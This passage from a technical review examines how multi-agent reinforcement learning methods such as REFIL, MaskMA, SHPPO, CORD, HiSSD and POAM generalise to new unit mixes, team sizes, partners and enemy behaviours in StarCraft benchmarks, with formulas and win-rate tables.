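where *d* is the length of the queries and keys, and the sum runs over all units that *i* can see, including itself. The output for unit *i* is *h*ᵢ = Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ, a weighted average of the values. The cross-attention in Duan and colleagues' planner follows the same formula but matches parts of a plan with unit types.

Take a Stalker that sees one friendly Zealot and one enemy Zealot. To keep the arithmetic short, let each value be a single number that measures danger:

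| Unit | Score (*q* · *k* / √*d*) | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Stalker itself | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Friendly Zealot | 1 | 0.24 | −1 |
| Enemy Zealot | 2 | 0.67 | 2 |

The output, which measures danger, is 0.09 × 0 − 0.24 × 1 + 0.67 × 2, or about 1.09. If the friendly Zealot moves out of sight, its row disappears, the other attention weights grow to 0.12 and 0.88, and the output rises to 1.76. If the Zealot stays and an enemy Colossus arrives with a score of 2 and a value of 3, the table gains a row and the output becomes 1.85. The network uses the same learned parameters in all three situations, and the order of the rows does not affect the output.

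Attention counts poorly because it averages its inputs. With no friendly Zealot in sight, one enemy Zealot gives a danger of 1.76, two give 1.87 and five give 1.95, and the output can never exceed 2. Real networks run several attention calculations in parallel and can amplify small differences later, but an agent that has to distinguish five enemies from eight still gets a weaker signal than a sum would give.

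Attention can also leak information between agents. Iqbal and colleagues allow each agent's network only one attention layer during a fight. With two layers, the first layer's output for a teammate could contain details of an enemy that only the teammate can see, and the second layer would pass those details to the agent.

### Actions tied to their targets

An agent that can observe any number of enemies also needs a way to attack any of them. Iqbal and colleagues only partly solved this by assigning each enemy a numbered tag at the start of a fight and giving the agent one attack action for each tag, up to a fixed maximum.

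MaskMA, the method of Liu and colleagues, instead computes the score for an attack from the attacker's output *h*ᵢ and the target's output *h*ⱼ:

score(attack *j*) = *w*₁ · *h*ᵢ + *w*₂ · *h*ⱼ + *b*.

The same *w*₁, *w*₂ and *b* apply to every target, so the network produces one score per enemy, whether there are five or eight. It uses *h*ᵢ alone to score moves and other actions without a target. A softmax then turns all the scores into probabilities.

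This formula may be too simple for a mixed team. The term *w*₁ · *h*ᵢ is the same for every target, so it affects whether the agent attacks but not which enemy it prefers. A Stalker and a Zealot with the same enemies in range would rank them in the same order, unless *h*ⱼ already depends on who is attacking. A shared ranking encourages units to concentrate their fire, which is often good, but it makes it harder for a Stalker to pick a target that suits its longer range. A second layer in the scoring function would remove this limit.

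### Random subgroups

Iqbal and colleagues added a training method called REFIL to the attention network. They explain it with an example from football, in which an attacker who has broken through the defence has only the goalkeeper to beat and can ignore everyone else. The same situation comes up in five-a-side and eleven-a-side games, so a player who recognises it can use what they learned in one game in the other.

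In StarCraft nobody knows in advance which units matter to each other, so REFIL tries random groupings. For each episode, it draws a number *p* between 0 and 1 and puts each unit, friend or enemy, into one group with probability *p* and otherwise into the other. Each agent then makes two extra value estimates, one from the units in its own group and one from the units outside it. A mixing network, which sees the full state, combines all these estimates into a prediction of the team's return. The training loss is

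*L* = (1 − λ)*L*_full + λ*L*_groups,

with λ = 0.5, where *L*_full is the ordinary QMIX loss. During a fight the agents use all visible units and no groups.

When REFIL splits ten units into groups, any particular pair, such as a friendly Stalker and an enemy Zealot, ends up alone in a group about once in 250 splits. The network therefore sometimes has to estimate the value of that encounter without information about the rest of the battle. When the same encounter occurs in a new team, part of the situation is familiar. However, splitting can't create new encounters. Every subgroup of an all-Stalker fight contains only Stalkers, so agents trained only on same-type fights would get no practice with mixed pairs.

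Iqbal and colleagues first tested the idea in a game where eight agents, divided into two teams, had to gather with their teammates and could safely ignore the other team. Random splits worked better than splits by true team, and random splits within the true teams worked best. Training only on the random groups (λ = 1) failed in StarCraft, presumably because agents still have to act on the full scene.

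In the main StarCraft tests, teams of three to eight units fought armies identical to their own. One version used Stalkers and Zealots, another added up to two Colossi, and a third used Marines, Marauders (sturdier infantry) and up to two healers. REFIL won more often than the other methods in all three. But Iqbal and colleagues did not hold out any mixes for testing. If every ratio was possible, the Stalker and Zealot version had only 39 compositions, so agents had probably trained on all of them.

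According to Zhang and colleagues, the later papers *UPDeT* (2021) and *OPT* (2024) use transformers, networks built from attention layers, to process any number of units. During training, *FlickerFusion* (2025) drops random units from the input, and *MATTAR* (2024) alternates between team sizes.

### Eleven training maps and sixty new ones

MaskMA has the broadest test of this kind. Liu and colleagues trained one transformer to copy expert play on 11 SMAC maps, using 10,000 recorded fights for most maps and 50,000 for two. The input covers the last ten time steps of every unit on the field. During training, they hid a random share of the units from one another, from none to all, so that the model would learn to act on partial information. During testing, each unit attends only to the units around it.

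The model has six attention layers, and the method description does not explain how the model prevents the leak that Iqbal and colleagues warned about. The agents may therefore have had some information beyond their own observations.

On the training maps, MaskMA won 89.4% of fights, compared with 51.8% for MADT, an earlier transformer that trains each agent on its own observations. On 60 new maps, without further training, MaskMA won 77.8% and MADT 43.7%. All nine unit types had appeared on the learners' side in training, so the new maps contained new mixes and numbers of units but no new types.

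The average hides an enormous range, from 100% on 15 of the new maps to under 10% on four. Grouping the maps on which both sides have the same army makes the pattern clearer:

| Armies | New maps | MaskMA's average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Four, five or six Marines a side | 3 | 99.7% |
| Zerglings with one or more Banelings | 6 | 92.7% |
| Stalkers with Zealots, Colossi or both | 6 | 32.2% |

Zerglings are small melee units of the Zerg race, and Banelings are its exploding units. The worst results in the last row are 7.0% for two Stalkers and five Zealots, and 8.6% for two Stalkers and three Zealots. These fights aren't hard to learn, since agents that Zhang and colleagues trained directly on two Stalkers and three Zealots won 96.9% of the time. Limited vision doesn't explain the results either, because MaskMA won only 10.9% of the time even when its units could use information about the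 whole battlefield.

The training maps may explain this. Three of them gave the learners both Stalkers and Zealots, always three Stalkers and five Zealots, with a Colossus added in one map. The model could do well on these maps without learning how tactics should change with the ratio. SMAC's fixed scenarios also reward memorised sequences of moves, and the model learned by copying experts in those scenarios.

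Other new maps were probably easy because the learners had the stronger army. The same team of two Stalkers and three Zealots won between 82% and 97% of its fights against four five-unit armies from other races. Marines and Zerglings are individually much weaker than Stalkers and Zealots. In some other fights the advantage was so large that MADT also won more than 97%. Liu and colleagues do not report the win rates of agents trained on each new map for comparison.

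Training on more maps helped, with the largest improvement between five and eight maps. In another test, seven Marines never beat nine, but they won 80% of fights when another Marine joined them 20% of the way through. Eight Marines against nine was one of the training maps, which makes this result less surprising.

### A separate policy layer for each agent

Shared weights make it easy to add an agent, but agents with the same network may behave too much alike. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Scalable Collaboration*, try to give each agent its own style of behaviour. Their method, SHPPO, adds a small network that takes an agent's observation and memory and outputs three numbers, called latent variables. Another network uses these to generate the weights of one layer in the agent's policy, while the agents share all the other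 layers. This resembles the hypernetworks for robot teams, except that each agent must infer its role from its observations because it isn't given any agent's abilities.

The latent variables are meant to lead to a high team return, as predicted by a separate network that sees the whole team. Each agent's variables should also have fairly low uncertainty and be far from those of other agents.

In SHPPO's main task, each agent sees only its eight nearest teammates and ten nearest enemies, so the input length stays fixed as long as there are enough units.

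Guo and colleagues trained with seven Marines, two Marauders and a Medivac, the Terran healer, against eight Marines, three Marauders and a Medivac. They then added or removed a unit or two. These are the win rates, averaged over five seeds:

| Learners (Marines, Marauders, Medivacs) | Enemies | SHPPO | MAPPO, shared network | HAPPO, separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 2, 1 (training) | 8, 3, 1 | 71.2 | 62.7 | 76.3 |
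| 7, 1, 1 | 7, 3, 1 | 5.6 | 5.1 | 2.5 |
| 6, 2, 1 | 8, 2, 1 | 77.5 | 75.2 | 56.8 |
| 6, 2, 1 | 6, 3, 1 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 35.1 |
| 7, 2, 2 | 8, 3, 1 | 96.3 | 96.1 | 87.5 |
| 8, 2, 1 | 8, 3, 1 | 82.5 | 95.1 | 12.5 |
| 7, 3, 1 | 8, 3, 1 | 95.6 | 97.5 | 31.8 |

HAPPO, a relative of MAPPO that trains a separate network for each agent, did best in training and worst in the new fights, where it averaged 37.7%. Adding a Marine made the fight easier for the other two methods but made HAPPO perform much worse. HAPPO had no network for the added Marine, so Guo and colleagues used a copy of another Marine's network. The separate networks had apparently learned roles that made sense only in the original team.

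Ordinary MAPPO with a shared network averaged 71.9% in the new fights, slightly more than SHPPO's 70.0%. SHPPO's generated layer helped in the training fight but did not help overall when the mix changed. When Guo and colleagues trained on eight Marines against nine and tested on three other Marine fights, SHPPO averaged 43.4% and MAPPO 31.8%. Both results have wide margins of error.

### A controller that assigns roles

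*CORD* (Matsuyama, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses a controller that observes the whole team and assigns each agent a role, which is a list of numbers drawn from a probability distribution. Each agent's network then chooses an action based on the agent's observation and role. The agents are not fully independent because the controller needs everyone's observations during the fight, which Matsuyama and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

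The method adds two bonuses to the usual reward. The first increases with how much an agent's role depends on what its teammates are doing. The controller computes each agent's role distribution twice, once with information about the teammates and once with a constant in its place, and the bonus is the difference between the two distributions. The second bonus rewards variety among the roles. It is the determinant of a matrix with entries exp(−*d*ᵢⱼ), where *d*ᵢⱼ measures how different the roles of agents *i* and *j* are. For two agents the determinant is 1 − exp(−2*d*), which is 0 when their roles are identical and 0.86 when *d* = 1.

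Training used teams of three to seven units. Matsuyama and colleagues call teams of two and eight "unseen teams", though the unit types were familiar. CORD won more often than every other method in five of these eight tests. The table also shows REFIL and the attention network that REFIL builds on:

| Types | Units per side | Attention QMIX | REFIL | CORD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalkers, Zealots | 2 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
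| Stalkers, Zealots | 8 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Stalkers, Zealots, Colossi | 2 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Stalkers, Zealots, Colossi | 8 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Marines, Marauders, Medivacs | 2 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Marines, Marauders, Medivacs | 8 | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Marines | 2 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Marines | 8 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

REFIL averaged 0.52 and attention QMIX 0.27, although both use attention to process units separately. REFIL also did better in training, so its advantage may come from better learning in general, but a flexible architecture was not enough by itself.

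In the Marine tests, a method called ALMA won about 80% of its fights, well ahead of CORD. Matsuyama and colleagues suggest that CORD creates too many different roles when all units are alike.

Agents already get some practice in pairs as units die in training fights, so tests with eight units are better evidence than tests with two of how agents handle unfamiliar team sizes.

The "unseen agents" in *CORD* are the environment's built-in players, which take over part of the team. This changes how the teammates behave but not their type. In a resource-collection game, the role bonuses raised returns by about 50% with these built-in partners, compared with 20% in training and 4% in larger teams of trained agents.

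### Skills learned from recorded fights

*Learning Generalizable Skills from Offline Multi-Task Data for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Liu, Shu and colleagues, 2025) presents HiSSD, a method that learns from recordings and separates what is common to many battles from what is particular to one. One network turns each agent's observation into a list of numbers called a "common skill". It is trained so that the agents' common skills together are enough to predict the next state of the whole battle, with more weight given to moments that turned out better than expected.

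Another network produces a "task-specific skill", a list of numbers that training makes similar for agents in the same fight and different for agents in different fights. A final network chooses an action from the observation and both skills.

The main StarCraft results involve only Marines. HiSSD learned from fights of 3 against 3, 5 against 6 and 9 against 10. When trained on expert recordings of these fights, it won 98% to 99% of new fights with four, five or ten Marines a side, and 75.5% with twelve. When outnumbered, it won 86.3% of fights with 10 Marines against 11, but 35.3% with 7 against 8, 14.5% with 10 against 12 and 1.3% with 13 against 15.

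Across all nine new fights, HiSSD averaged 61.2%, compared with 46.8% for behaviour cloning. Without the common skills, its average fell to 45.8%, so its advantage over behaviour cloning seems to depend on them. These skills may describe how to focus fire or retreat, but a team of Marines has only one unit type, so the results don't show whether an agent could use them beside a different kind of unit.

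Liu, Shu and colleagues also define a set of fights with Stalkers and Zealots, which is much better for studying mixed teams. Training covers 2 Stalkers with 3 Zealots, 2 with 4, and 3 with 5. The nine test fights use other numbers of the same two types. Four of them, such as three of each, match the total team size of a training fight, so only the ratio changes. Zealots outnumber Stalkers in every training fight, but one test fight has four Stalkers and three Zealots.

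### Choosing among several trained policies

ADAPT (Zhang et al., AAAI 2026) trains each agent separately, without access to other agents' observations. Each agent's network processes units one at a time, keeps a memory of them between steps and combines them with attention. It computes the values of moves from an average over all units and scores an attack on each enemy with a shared function. An extra training loss encourages larger changes in the observation to produce larger changes in the network's internal state.

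Separate training raises an awkward question when the team grows: which of the trained policies should control the new agent? ADAPT lets all the policies compete at every step. Each proposes its best action, and the agent takes the one with the highest ratio

*F* = max *Q*ₜ / max *Q*₀,

where *Q*ₜ is the policy's value estimate now and *Q*₀ is its estimate at the start of the fight. Dividing by *Q*₀ stops a policy from winning merely because it always overestimates. It offers less protection if an estimate becomes too high partway through an unfamiliar fight.

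The only StarCraft transfer tests use Marines. These are the win rates:

| Training and test | ADAPT | ADAPT, majority vote | UPDeT | OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 3 against 3, tested on 5 against 5 | 47.2 | 43.1 | 39.0 | 15.1 |
| Trained on 5 against 5, tested on 7 against 7 | 85.8 | 73.4 | 63.0 | 80.1 |

All these networks can process any number of units, but ADAPT's win rate still fell from 98.8% in its three-a-side training fights to 47.2% with two more Marines on each side, though the Marines themselves were unchanged. *PC3D* (2026) also varies only the team size.

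### Retrieving old fights

*Multi-agent In-context Coordination via Decentralized Memory Retrieval* keeps the network's weights fixed and changes its input instead. The method summarises each recorded sequence of play as a list of numbers. During a new fight, an agent looks up the recordings most similar to its situation so far and places them before its own recent history. A transformer processes the whole sequence and chooses the next action.

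A summary based on one agent's view could leave out what the team is doing, so training starts with a model that receives information about all agents. Each agent's own model then learns to produce similar summaries from local information.

The agents get several practice episodes in the new task. In episode *t* of *T*, each entry in the memory comes from the old recordings with probability exp(−λ*t*/*T*), and otherwise from the new episodes. If λ were 2, the share of old recordings would fall to about 14% by the last episode. When choosing among recordings, the agents also favour those with high returns for the team and for the individual agent.

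The paper reports faster adaptation to unseen tasks than earlier methods, but this is not zero-shot generalisation. In its first mixed fight, an agent whose recordings all come from same-type fights could only retrieve one of those, such as an all-Stalker battle. After a few episodes it could retrieve its own mixed fights. That would be useful where a few defeats are acceptable, but the agent would be gaining some of the missing training experience rather than generalising without it.

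### What was new in each test

| Method | Training fights | Test fights | New number of units? | New mix of types? | Type never seen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFIL | 3 to 8 units, random mixes | Same as training | No | None held out | No |
| MaskMA | 11 maps | 60 other maps | Yes | On many maps | No |
| SHPPO, mixed team | 7 Marines, 2 Marauders, 1 Medivac | One unit more or fewer | Yes | New ratios | No |
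| SHPPO, Marines | 8 against 9 | Three other sizes | Yes | No | No |
| CORD | 3 to 7 units | 2 or 8 units | Yes | Only as a result of the new size | No |
| HiSSD, Marines | Three sizes | Nine other sizes | Yes | No | No |
| HiSSD, Stalkers and Zealots | Three ratios | Nine other combinations | In five of nine | Yes | No |
| ADAPT | 3 or 5 Marines a side | 5 or 7 Marines a side | Yes | No | No |
| Memory retrieval | Several StarCraft tasks | Other tasks, with practice | Varies | Varies | Not tested separately |
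| PC3D | Some team sizes | Other team sizes | Yes | No | No |

Many of the "unseen tasks" in this research change only the number of Marines. They reasonably test whether a policy can work in a larger or smaller team, but they provide almost no evidence about teams that mix unit types. Even MaskMA's 60 new maps don't isolate the effect of the mix, because none has the same two army sizes as a training map. Any defeat could therefore be due to the change in army size.

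Tests of new unit types are missing because a network that processes units separately can accept a new type only if the description of each unit has room for it. MaskMA's unit labels have a spare tenth position, but it was never used in training.

### What shared weights leave unlearned

The design of unit-by-unit networks produces some generalisation, though it is sometimes presented as if it were enough on its own. A Zealot looks the same to the network wherever it appears in the list, so the network doesn't have to learn about it again for every slot. But the network must still learn how a Stalker should act next to a Zealot.

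The attention formula makes the gap easy to see. Suppose the descriptions contain only unit types, and the agents train in all-Stalker and all-Zealot teams. Training uses only two of the four possible scores:

| Unit that is looking | Score for a Stalker | Score for a Zealot |
|---|---|---|
| Stalker | Used in training | Never used |
| Zealot | Never used | Used in training |

Training adjusts the Stalker's query in some fights and the Zealot's key in others, but no fight includes both units. Every weight is trained, yet the product of that query and key could be almost anything. If a Stalker's attention score is 0 for itself and 3 for the Zealot, the Zealot gets 95% of the attention. If the Zealot's score is −3, it gets 5%. Two networks that differed only in this score would behave identically throughout training.

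Real descriptions also include health and position, which might push the unused scores towards sensible values. It is unknown how often this happens, because no study here has trained such a network only in same-type teams and then tested it in mixed ones.

It is also not enough for the unit types to have appeared together in training. MaskMA was trained on Stalkers and Zealots together, but always in the same numbers, and it failed with other ratios. Its advantage over MADT was about as large on familiar maps (38 percentage points) as on new ones (34). When Liu and colleagues removed parts of MaskMA, they reported the results for the training maps. Random masking alone gave a win rate of 39.9%, target-based actions alone gave 41.6%, and the two together gave 89.4%. These parts clearly help one model learn many fights, but the experiment doesn't show that they help it with new mixes.

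A fair test of the architecture would keep every team at five units, so that the attention network could be compared with an ordinary network with fixed slots. Both networks would train on the same mixes of unit types, with the types placed in random slots, and then be tested on the same held-out mixes. If the attention network's win rate fell less, the difference would be due to its architecture.

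Until someone runs that test, the closest comparison is the fight between two groups of five Marines, which three of the methods faced without training on it. ADAPT, trained only on three against three, won 47%. HiSSD, trained on three different Marine fights, including five against six, won 99%. MaskMA, trained on 11 maps, also including five against six, won 100%. All three methods process units separately, and the two that did well had trained on a greater variety of fights, but the methods also differ in many other ways.

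## Teammates and opponents whose behaviour is unfamiliar

When a Zealot replaces a Stalker in a team, the ego agent gets a teammate with a shorter weapon range, and usually one that charges instead of hanging back. In the equation for the ego agent's environment, the swap changes both *P*, which describes what actions do, and π², which describes how the teammate chooses them. But a unit's type doesn't determine its behaviour. Ellis and colleagues explain that in one SMAC scenario, six Zealots have to block a narrow corridor to beat 24 Zerglings. A Zealot trained there would be poorly matched with one that learned to charge.

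Teammates trained on other mixes may also act badly in a new mix, so a test with new unit types measures several difficulties at once. Experiments that keep every unit's type and change only the partners' policies isolate the effect of behaviour, which can be large. Teams of five Marines trained with MAPPO lost about half their return when agents from other training runs replaced some of their members. The same effect may explain why a second diffusion planner made Duan and colleagues' MAPPO teams perform worse.

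### Working with strangers

Research on ad hoc teamwork usually puts a single learner among partners it did not train with. In *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Wang, Durugkar and colleagues (2024) extend the problem to several learners. For each episode, they draw a number *N* between 1 and one less than the team size. Learners fill *N* places, and agents from a separately trained team fill the rest.

A small game shows why it isn't enough to train one learner and copy it. Three agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one of them chooses 1. Strangers choose 1 with probability ⅓. A single learner teamed with two strangers wins 4/9 of the time whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn. Two copies of the same policy teamed with one stranger win at most 4/9 of the time. But if two learners train together, one can learn to always choose 0 and the other to always choose 1. They win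 whenever the stranger chooses 0, which is ⅔ of the time.

To produce strangers, Wang and colleagues trained teams with QMIX, VDN, MAPPO, independent PPO and independent Q-learning. They used four SMAC fights and a predator-prey game in which at least two of three predators must touch the prey at the same moment. The learners' side has only one unit type in each task. These are the average returns of two of the algorithms, on a scale where a perfect StarCraft fight earns about 20:

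| Task | MAPPO, own team | MAPPO, mixed with other algorithms | Independent PPO, own team | Independent PPO, mixed with other algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey | 10.6 | 3.4 | 17.0 | 3.8 |
| 5 Marines against 6 | 18.8 | 9.8 | 16.7 | 10.4 |
| 3 Stalkers against 5 Zealots | 16.9 | 11.6 | 11.8 | 10.8 |
| 10 Marines against 11 | 19.9 | 17.1 | 19.0 | 17.6 |

Unfamiliar partners reduce performance a lot in the first two tasks but little in the last, where the algorithms had probably all learned to fight in much the same way. The table also makes the problem look more common than it is, because Wang and colleagues chose tasks in which changing partners mattered and dropped at least four others in which it mattered less, including even fights with three or eight Marines on each side.

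### Learning a teammate's habits by watching

Wang and colleagues' method, POAM (policy optimisation with agent modelling), gives each learner a running summary of how its teammates behave. A network with memory reads the learner's own observations and actions and turns them into an embedding *e*. During training, two more networks use *e* to predict what each teammate currently sees and does. The loss is

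*L* = ‖*ô*(*e*) − *o*‖² − log *p*(*a* | *e*),

where *o* and *a* are the teammates' true observations and actions, and *ô* is the predicted observation. The loss is low only if *e* contains useful information about the teammates. The policy receives *e* as an extra input. During a fight, the learner can compute it from its own history, without seeing what its teammates see.

The critic also learns from the strangers' experience, which is useful early on because the strangers already know how to play, while the policy learns only from the learners' own actions. After training, POAM's predictions became more accurate over the course of an episode, so the agents were picking up information about their partners by watching them.

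The most informative comparison is between POAM and the same method without the embedding. With partners from training, POAM reached higher returns in predator-prey and the two smaller StarCraft fights, but the simpler method caught up in the larger Marine fights. Both methods did worse with partners from new runs of the same five algorithms, where POAM had a clear lead in the same three tasks and a small one in the other two.

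Wang and colleagues also trained learners with partners from MAPPO, QMIX and independent Q-learning, then tested them with partners from independent PPO and VDN. POAM again generally did better than the version without the embedding. However, each held-out algorithm closely resembles one in the training set, which makes the test easier. In predator-prey, independent PPO agents scored 8.8 with MAPPO partners but between 1.5 and 2.7 with the rest. VDN agents scored 8.7 with QMIX partners and at most 4.4 with the others. Holding out both algorithms in a similar pair would make the test harder.

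POAM's learners act separately, but in *Sequence Modeling for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* a single transformer controls all the learners. It takes their recent observations and actions and chooses their next actions one after another, so the second learner's choice can depend on the first's. It has no separate task of predicting teammates. In the fight between three Stalkers and five Zealots, it got higher returns than POAM with unfamiliar partners from all five algorithms, and it needed less than half as many training steps. Its returns fell without access to past observations, which suggests that observing partners over time helps.

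However, the transformer also pools the learners' observations during the fight. The version of POAM in this comparison gives the pooled observations only to its critic, so each agent acts on its own view. Some of the transformer's advantage may therefore come from better coordination among the learners rather than better understanding of the strangers. Separate scores for fights with one learner and two strangers would help settle this, because a single learner has no other learners' observations to pool.

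### Drones, observers and a new partner

In *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, LeRoy and Kolb (2025) argue that independent PPO may not overfit to its partners at all. They trained teams of two drones and two observers. The drones capture moving targets but have a limited view and limited battery life. The observers spot targets and make them visible to nearby drones. Because the roles are so different, a team has to coordinate to do well.

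LeRoy and Kolb compared three training methods. In the standard method, each agent learns its own policy alongside the same three partners, which are also learning. With rotating partners, each agent has three policies trained by different algorithms, and the program picks one for each episode. The final comparison used only the PPO policies. The third method used one shared policy for both drones and another for both observers.

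For the test, they replaced one agent's policy in each episode with a policy trained by double deep Q-learning, an algorithm that none of the teams had met. These are the mean rewards and standard deviations:

| Training method | Familiar partners | One new partner |
|---|---|---|
| Shared policies | −4.2 ± 24.7 | 6.0 ± 35.9 |
| Independent PPO | 125.1 ± 141.6 | 129.4 ± 153.7 |
| Rotating partners | 153.4 ± 157.4 | 174.5 ± 180.3 |

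Independent PPO earned about as much with the new partner as without it. LeRoy and Kolb suggest that its partners changed too often during training for it to settle into an "arbitrary handshake", a habit that works only with particular teammates.

The results are too noisy to establish this. LeRoy and Kolb do not report how many test episodes they averaged over. If there were 100 in each condition, the standard error of the change in independent PPO's score would be about 21 points, so the data would be compatible with a true loss of 30 points. Rotating partners gives a 35% higher mean score with the new partner, and the overlapping standard deviations don't rule out a real advantage. The advantage would be clear with 1,000 episodes per condition but doubtful with 100.

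The experiment also lacks a test with a partner that acts at random. If the other three agents could earn nearly as much with a useless partner, a stable score would be weak evidence of coordination. The shared policies barely learned the task, so their low score with a new partner isn't evidence of overfitting.

Wang and colleagues found the opposite for the same algorithm. Their independent PPO predators lost more than three quarters of their return with unfamiliar teammates, and their teams of five Marines lost over a third. The agents in those teams shared a network, while LeRoy and Kolb's had separate ones, which may explain some of the difference. Independent PPO agents can evidently learn habits that work only with their own team, though they may not do so in every game.

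### Enemies that follow a single order

Standard StarCraft benchmarks barely test unfamiliar enemy behaviour. In SMAC, the enemies follow one command in the map file, which tells them to advance towards a point and attack what they meet on the way. Samvelyan and colleagues describe the enemy as the game's own AI at its "very difficult" setting, but *SMAClite* (2023), which introduces a lightweight version of SMAC, concludes that this AI never gives the units any orders. Its developers tested this by removing the AI player from the game and by changing the difficulty in three scenarios while keeping the same random seed. Changing the difficulty made no difference to what the enemies did, and the rewards of randomly acting agents matched to at least ten decimal places.

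SMAX, a faster simulator modelled on SMAC, has a similar limitation. Its SMACv2 scenarios draw teams at random, but *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (2026) describes the enemy as following a fixed rule of attacking the nearest visible unit. An agent can therefore face every mix of enemy units while the enemy always fights the same way.

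Several projects have tried to fix this. *Value-based CTDE Methods in Symmetric Two-team Markov Game* (2022) modifies SMAC so that both armies can learn. *SMAC-Hard* (2024) lets researchers write and mix enemy scripts, then test agents on unseen scripts. It reports that learned policies transfer poorly to these. *SLICR* (2026) adds enemy teams trained with VDN, QMIX and QTRAN, another value-based algorithm.

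The most detailed results come from Kim, Byeon and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They kept the armies fixed in five SMAX scenarios and varied how the enemies behaved: whether they shot, whom they attacked, whether they stuck with a target, where they moved and whom they followed. This gave 63 enemy strategies, each with three starting distances, for a total of 189 configurations. Every setting in the held-out configurations also appears in training, so the test is out-of-combination in behaviour.

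These are the average win rates on training configurations and held-out ones:

| Configurations in training | MAPPO: training / held-out | MAPPO that infers the configuration: training / held-out | LEICA: training / held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75.7 / 66.5 | 83.3 / 75.2 | 94.9 / 89.4 |
| 10 | 53.7 / 19.7 | 56.4 / 27.0 | 76.1 / 55.1 |
| 30 | 53.5 / 17.2 | 53.6 / 18.2 | 63.5 / 33.9 |

MAPPO's win rate falls by 34 and 36 points in the lower two rows, as large a drop as for Duan and colleagues' five-unit teams, although no unit type changed. Some of the drop occurs because the training enemies are less dangerous on average than the held-out ones. In one of the 10 training configurations and five of the 30, the enemies never shoot, while all the held-out enemies do. If MAPPO won every fight against the harmless enemies, it won about 49% and 44% of the rest, which still leaves falls of 29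 and 27 points. Enemies that wander at random are also more common in training and are probably easier to beat. Agents trained directly on the held-out configurations would provide a fairer baseline.

The middle method, which infers the configuration from the agent's history, gained only 1 to 9 points on held-out enemies. This may be because an agent can recognise that its enemies chase the closest unit without having learned that it can lure them away.

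Kim and colleagues' own method, LEICA, rewards that second step. It separates what the team's actions change immediately, such as its own positions and the enemies' health, from what mainly depends on the enemy. A learned model then estimates how much each immediate change affects the enemy's next response. Each agent receives a bonus

*r* = Σ *w*ⱼΔⱼ,

where Δⱼ is how much more its action changes quantity *j* than its average action would. The weight *w*ⱼ is high if *j* strongly affects the enemy's response or the critic's value estimate. In a fight between three Stalkers and six Zealots, the largest weights were on the Stalkers' positions early in training and later shifted towards the Zealots' health.

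With 10 training configurations, removing the bonus cut LEICA's win rate against held-out enemies from about 56% to 28%, close to that of the method that only infers the configuration. But LEICA also wins more often against familiar enemies, so some of its advantage comes from learning to fight better in general. With 30 training configurations, it loses about two thirds of the held-out fights.

### Adapting to partners and opponents together

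In *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) train one agent, the learner, to adapt to both teammates and opponents. Their method, MRDG, keeps a memory of what other agents saw and did. At each step, it finds the stored situations most similar to the learner's current one and identifies the most common action in them for each of the other agents. A hypernetwork uses these actions and the agents' positions in the team to generate the first two layers of the learner's policy. During training, the learner also meets teammates and opponents from a growing pool of saved policies.

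After training with three and eight Marines a side, MRDG won 76% of fights with five Marines against six. Three earlier methods won 58%, 41% and 29%. This is good evidence of transfer to a new team size with new teammates, but little evidence of transfer to unfamiliar enemies, since Wang, Jin and colleagues describe no change to SMAC's enemy script.

Their experiments in Melting Pot, a collection of games in which players' interests partly conflict, are more relevant to opponents. MRDG had the highest average score in all six games. In Clean Up, where someone has to do unrewarded work that benefits everyone, it scored 233, compared with 152 for the best alternative. In Stag Hunt, where hunting together gives the highest reward but fails if the partner defects, it led by only 14.6 to 13.7. Its Stag Hunt score fell to 7.0 without the hypernetwork and to 7.9 without the pool of policies, so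 exposure to varied behaviour in training mattered about as much as the network used to respond to it.

Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, choose among specialists instead of generating a new policy. They argue that a single policy trained with many partners tends to settle on behaviour that is acceptable with everyone and ideal with nobody. Their method first groups the training partners by how well they work together. For two pairs A and B, the similarity is

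*s*(A, B) = (return of A₁ with B₂ + return of B₁ with A₂) / (return of A₁ with A₂ + return of B₁ with B₂).

If both pairs earn 100 with their usual partners, and the swapped pairs earn 60 and 80, the similarity is 140/200, or 0.7. A clustering algorithm groups the partners, and a specialist learns to work with each group.

A separate network for each group then learns to predict its members' intentions, such as fetching an onion or delivering a dish, and a general network learns from all the groups. When a new partner arrives, the agent compares each group network's predictions with the general network's and uses the specialist whose group matches best. It starts with a random specialist because it hasn't yet seen the partner act.

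Ni and colleagues tested this in seven kitchens from Overcooked, the two-player cooking game, with partners trained to have different preferences. The method matched or beat a single general policy in six kitchens when agents could see everything, and in all seven when they couldn't. In the hardest kitchen, its lead grew as the number of training partners rose from 5 to 75.

A StarCraft version would have more to infer, because Overcooked has one partner, while an agent in a five-unit team has four teammates and at least as many enemies, each of which might behave differently. Someone would also have to define the intentions, although in Overcooked the six basic actions worked nearly as well as a list of 44 intentions. The agent can choose only from specialists it already has, so it would respond to a partner unlike any in training with behaviour designed for a different partner.

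### When the unit type is hidden or new

Inferring a unit's abilities from its behaviour could be most useful when its label doesn't help, as with a Colossus that never appeared in training. Once the Colossus hits several units from a distance, an observer can estimate its range and damage. A network like POAM's could then treat it like other long-range units.

That would work only if the network had learned to detect such differences. Training on Marines does not teach an encoder to represent weapon range, because every Marine has the same range. The evidence may also come too late if the first few shots decide the fight. Small errors could matter too. With the numbers used earlier, Mahajan and colleagues' bounds allow the entire return to be lost when each ability is off by about 0.03, though that limit is very loose.

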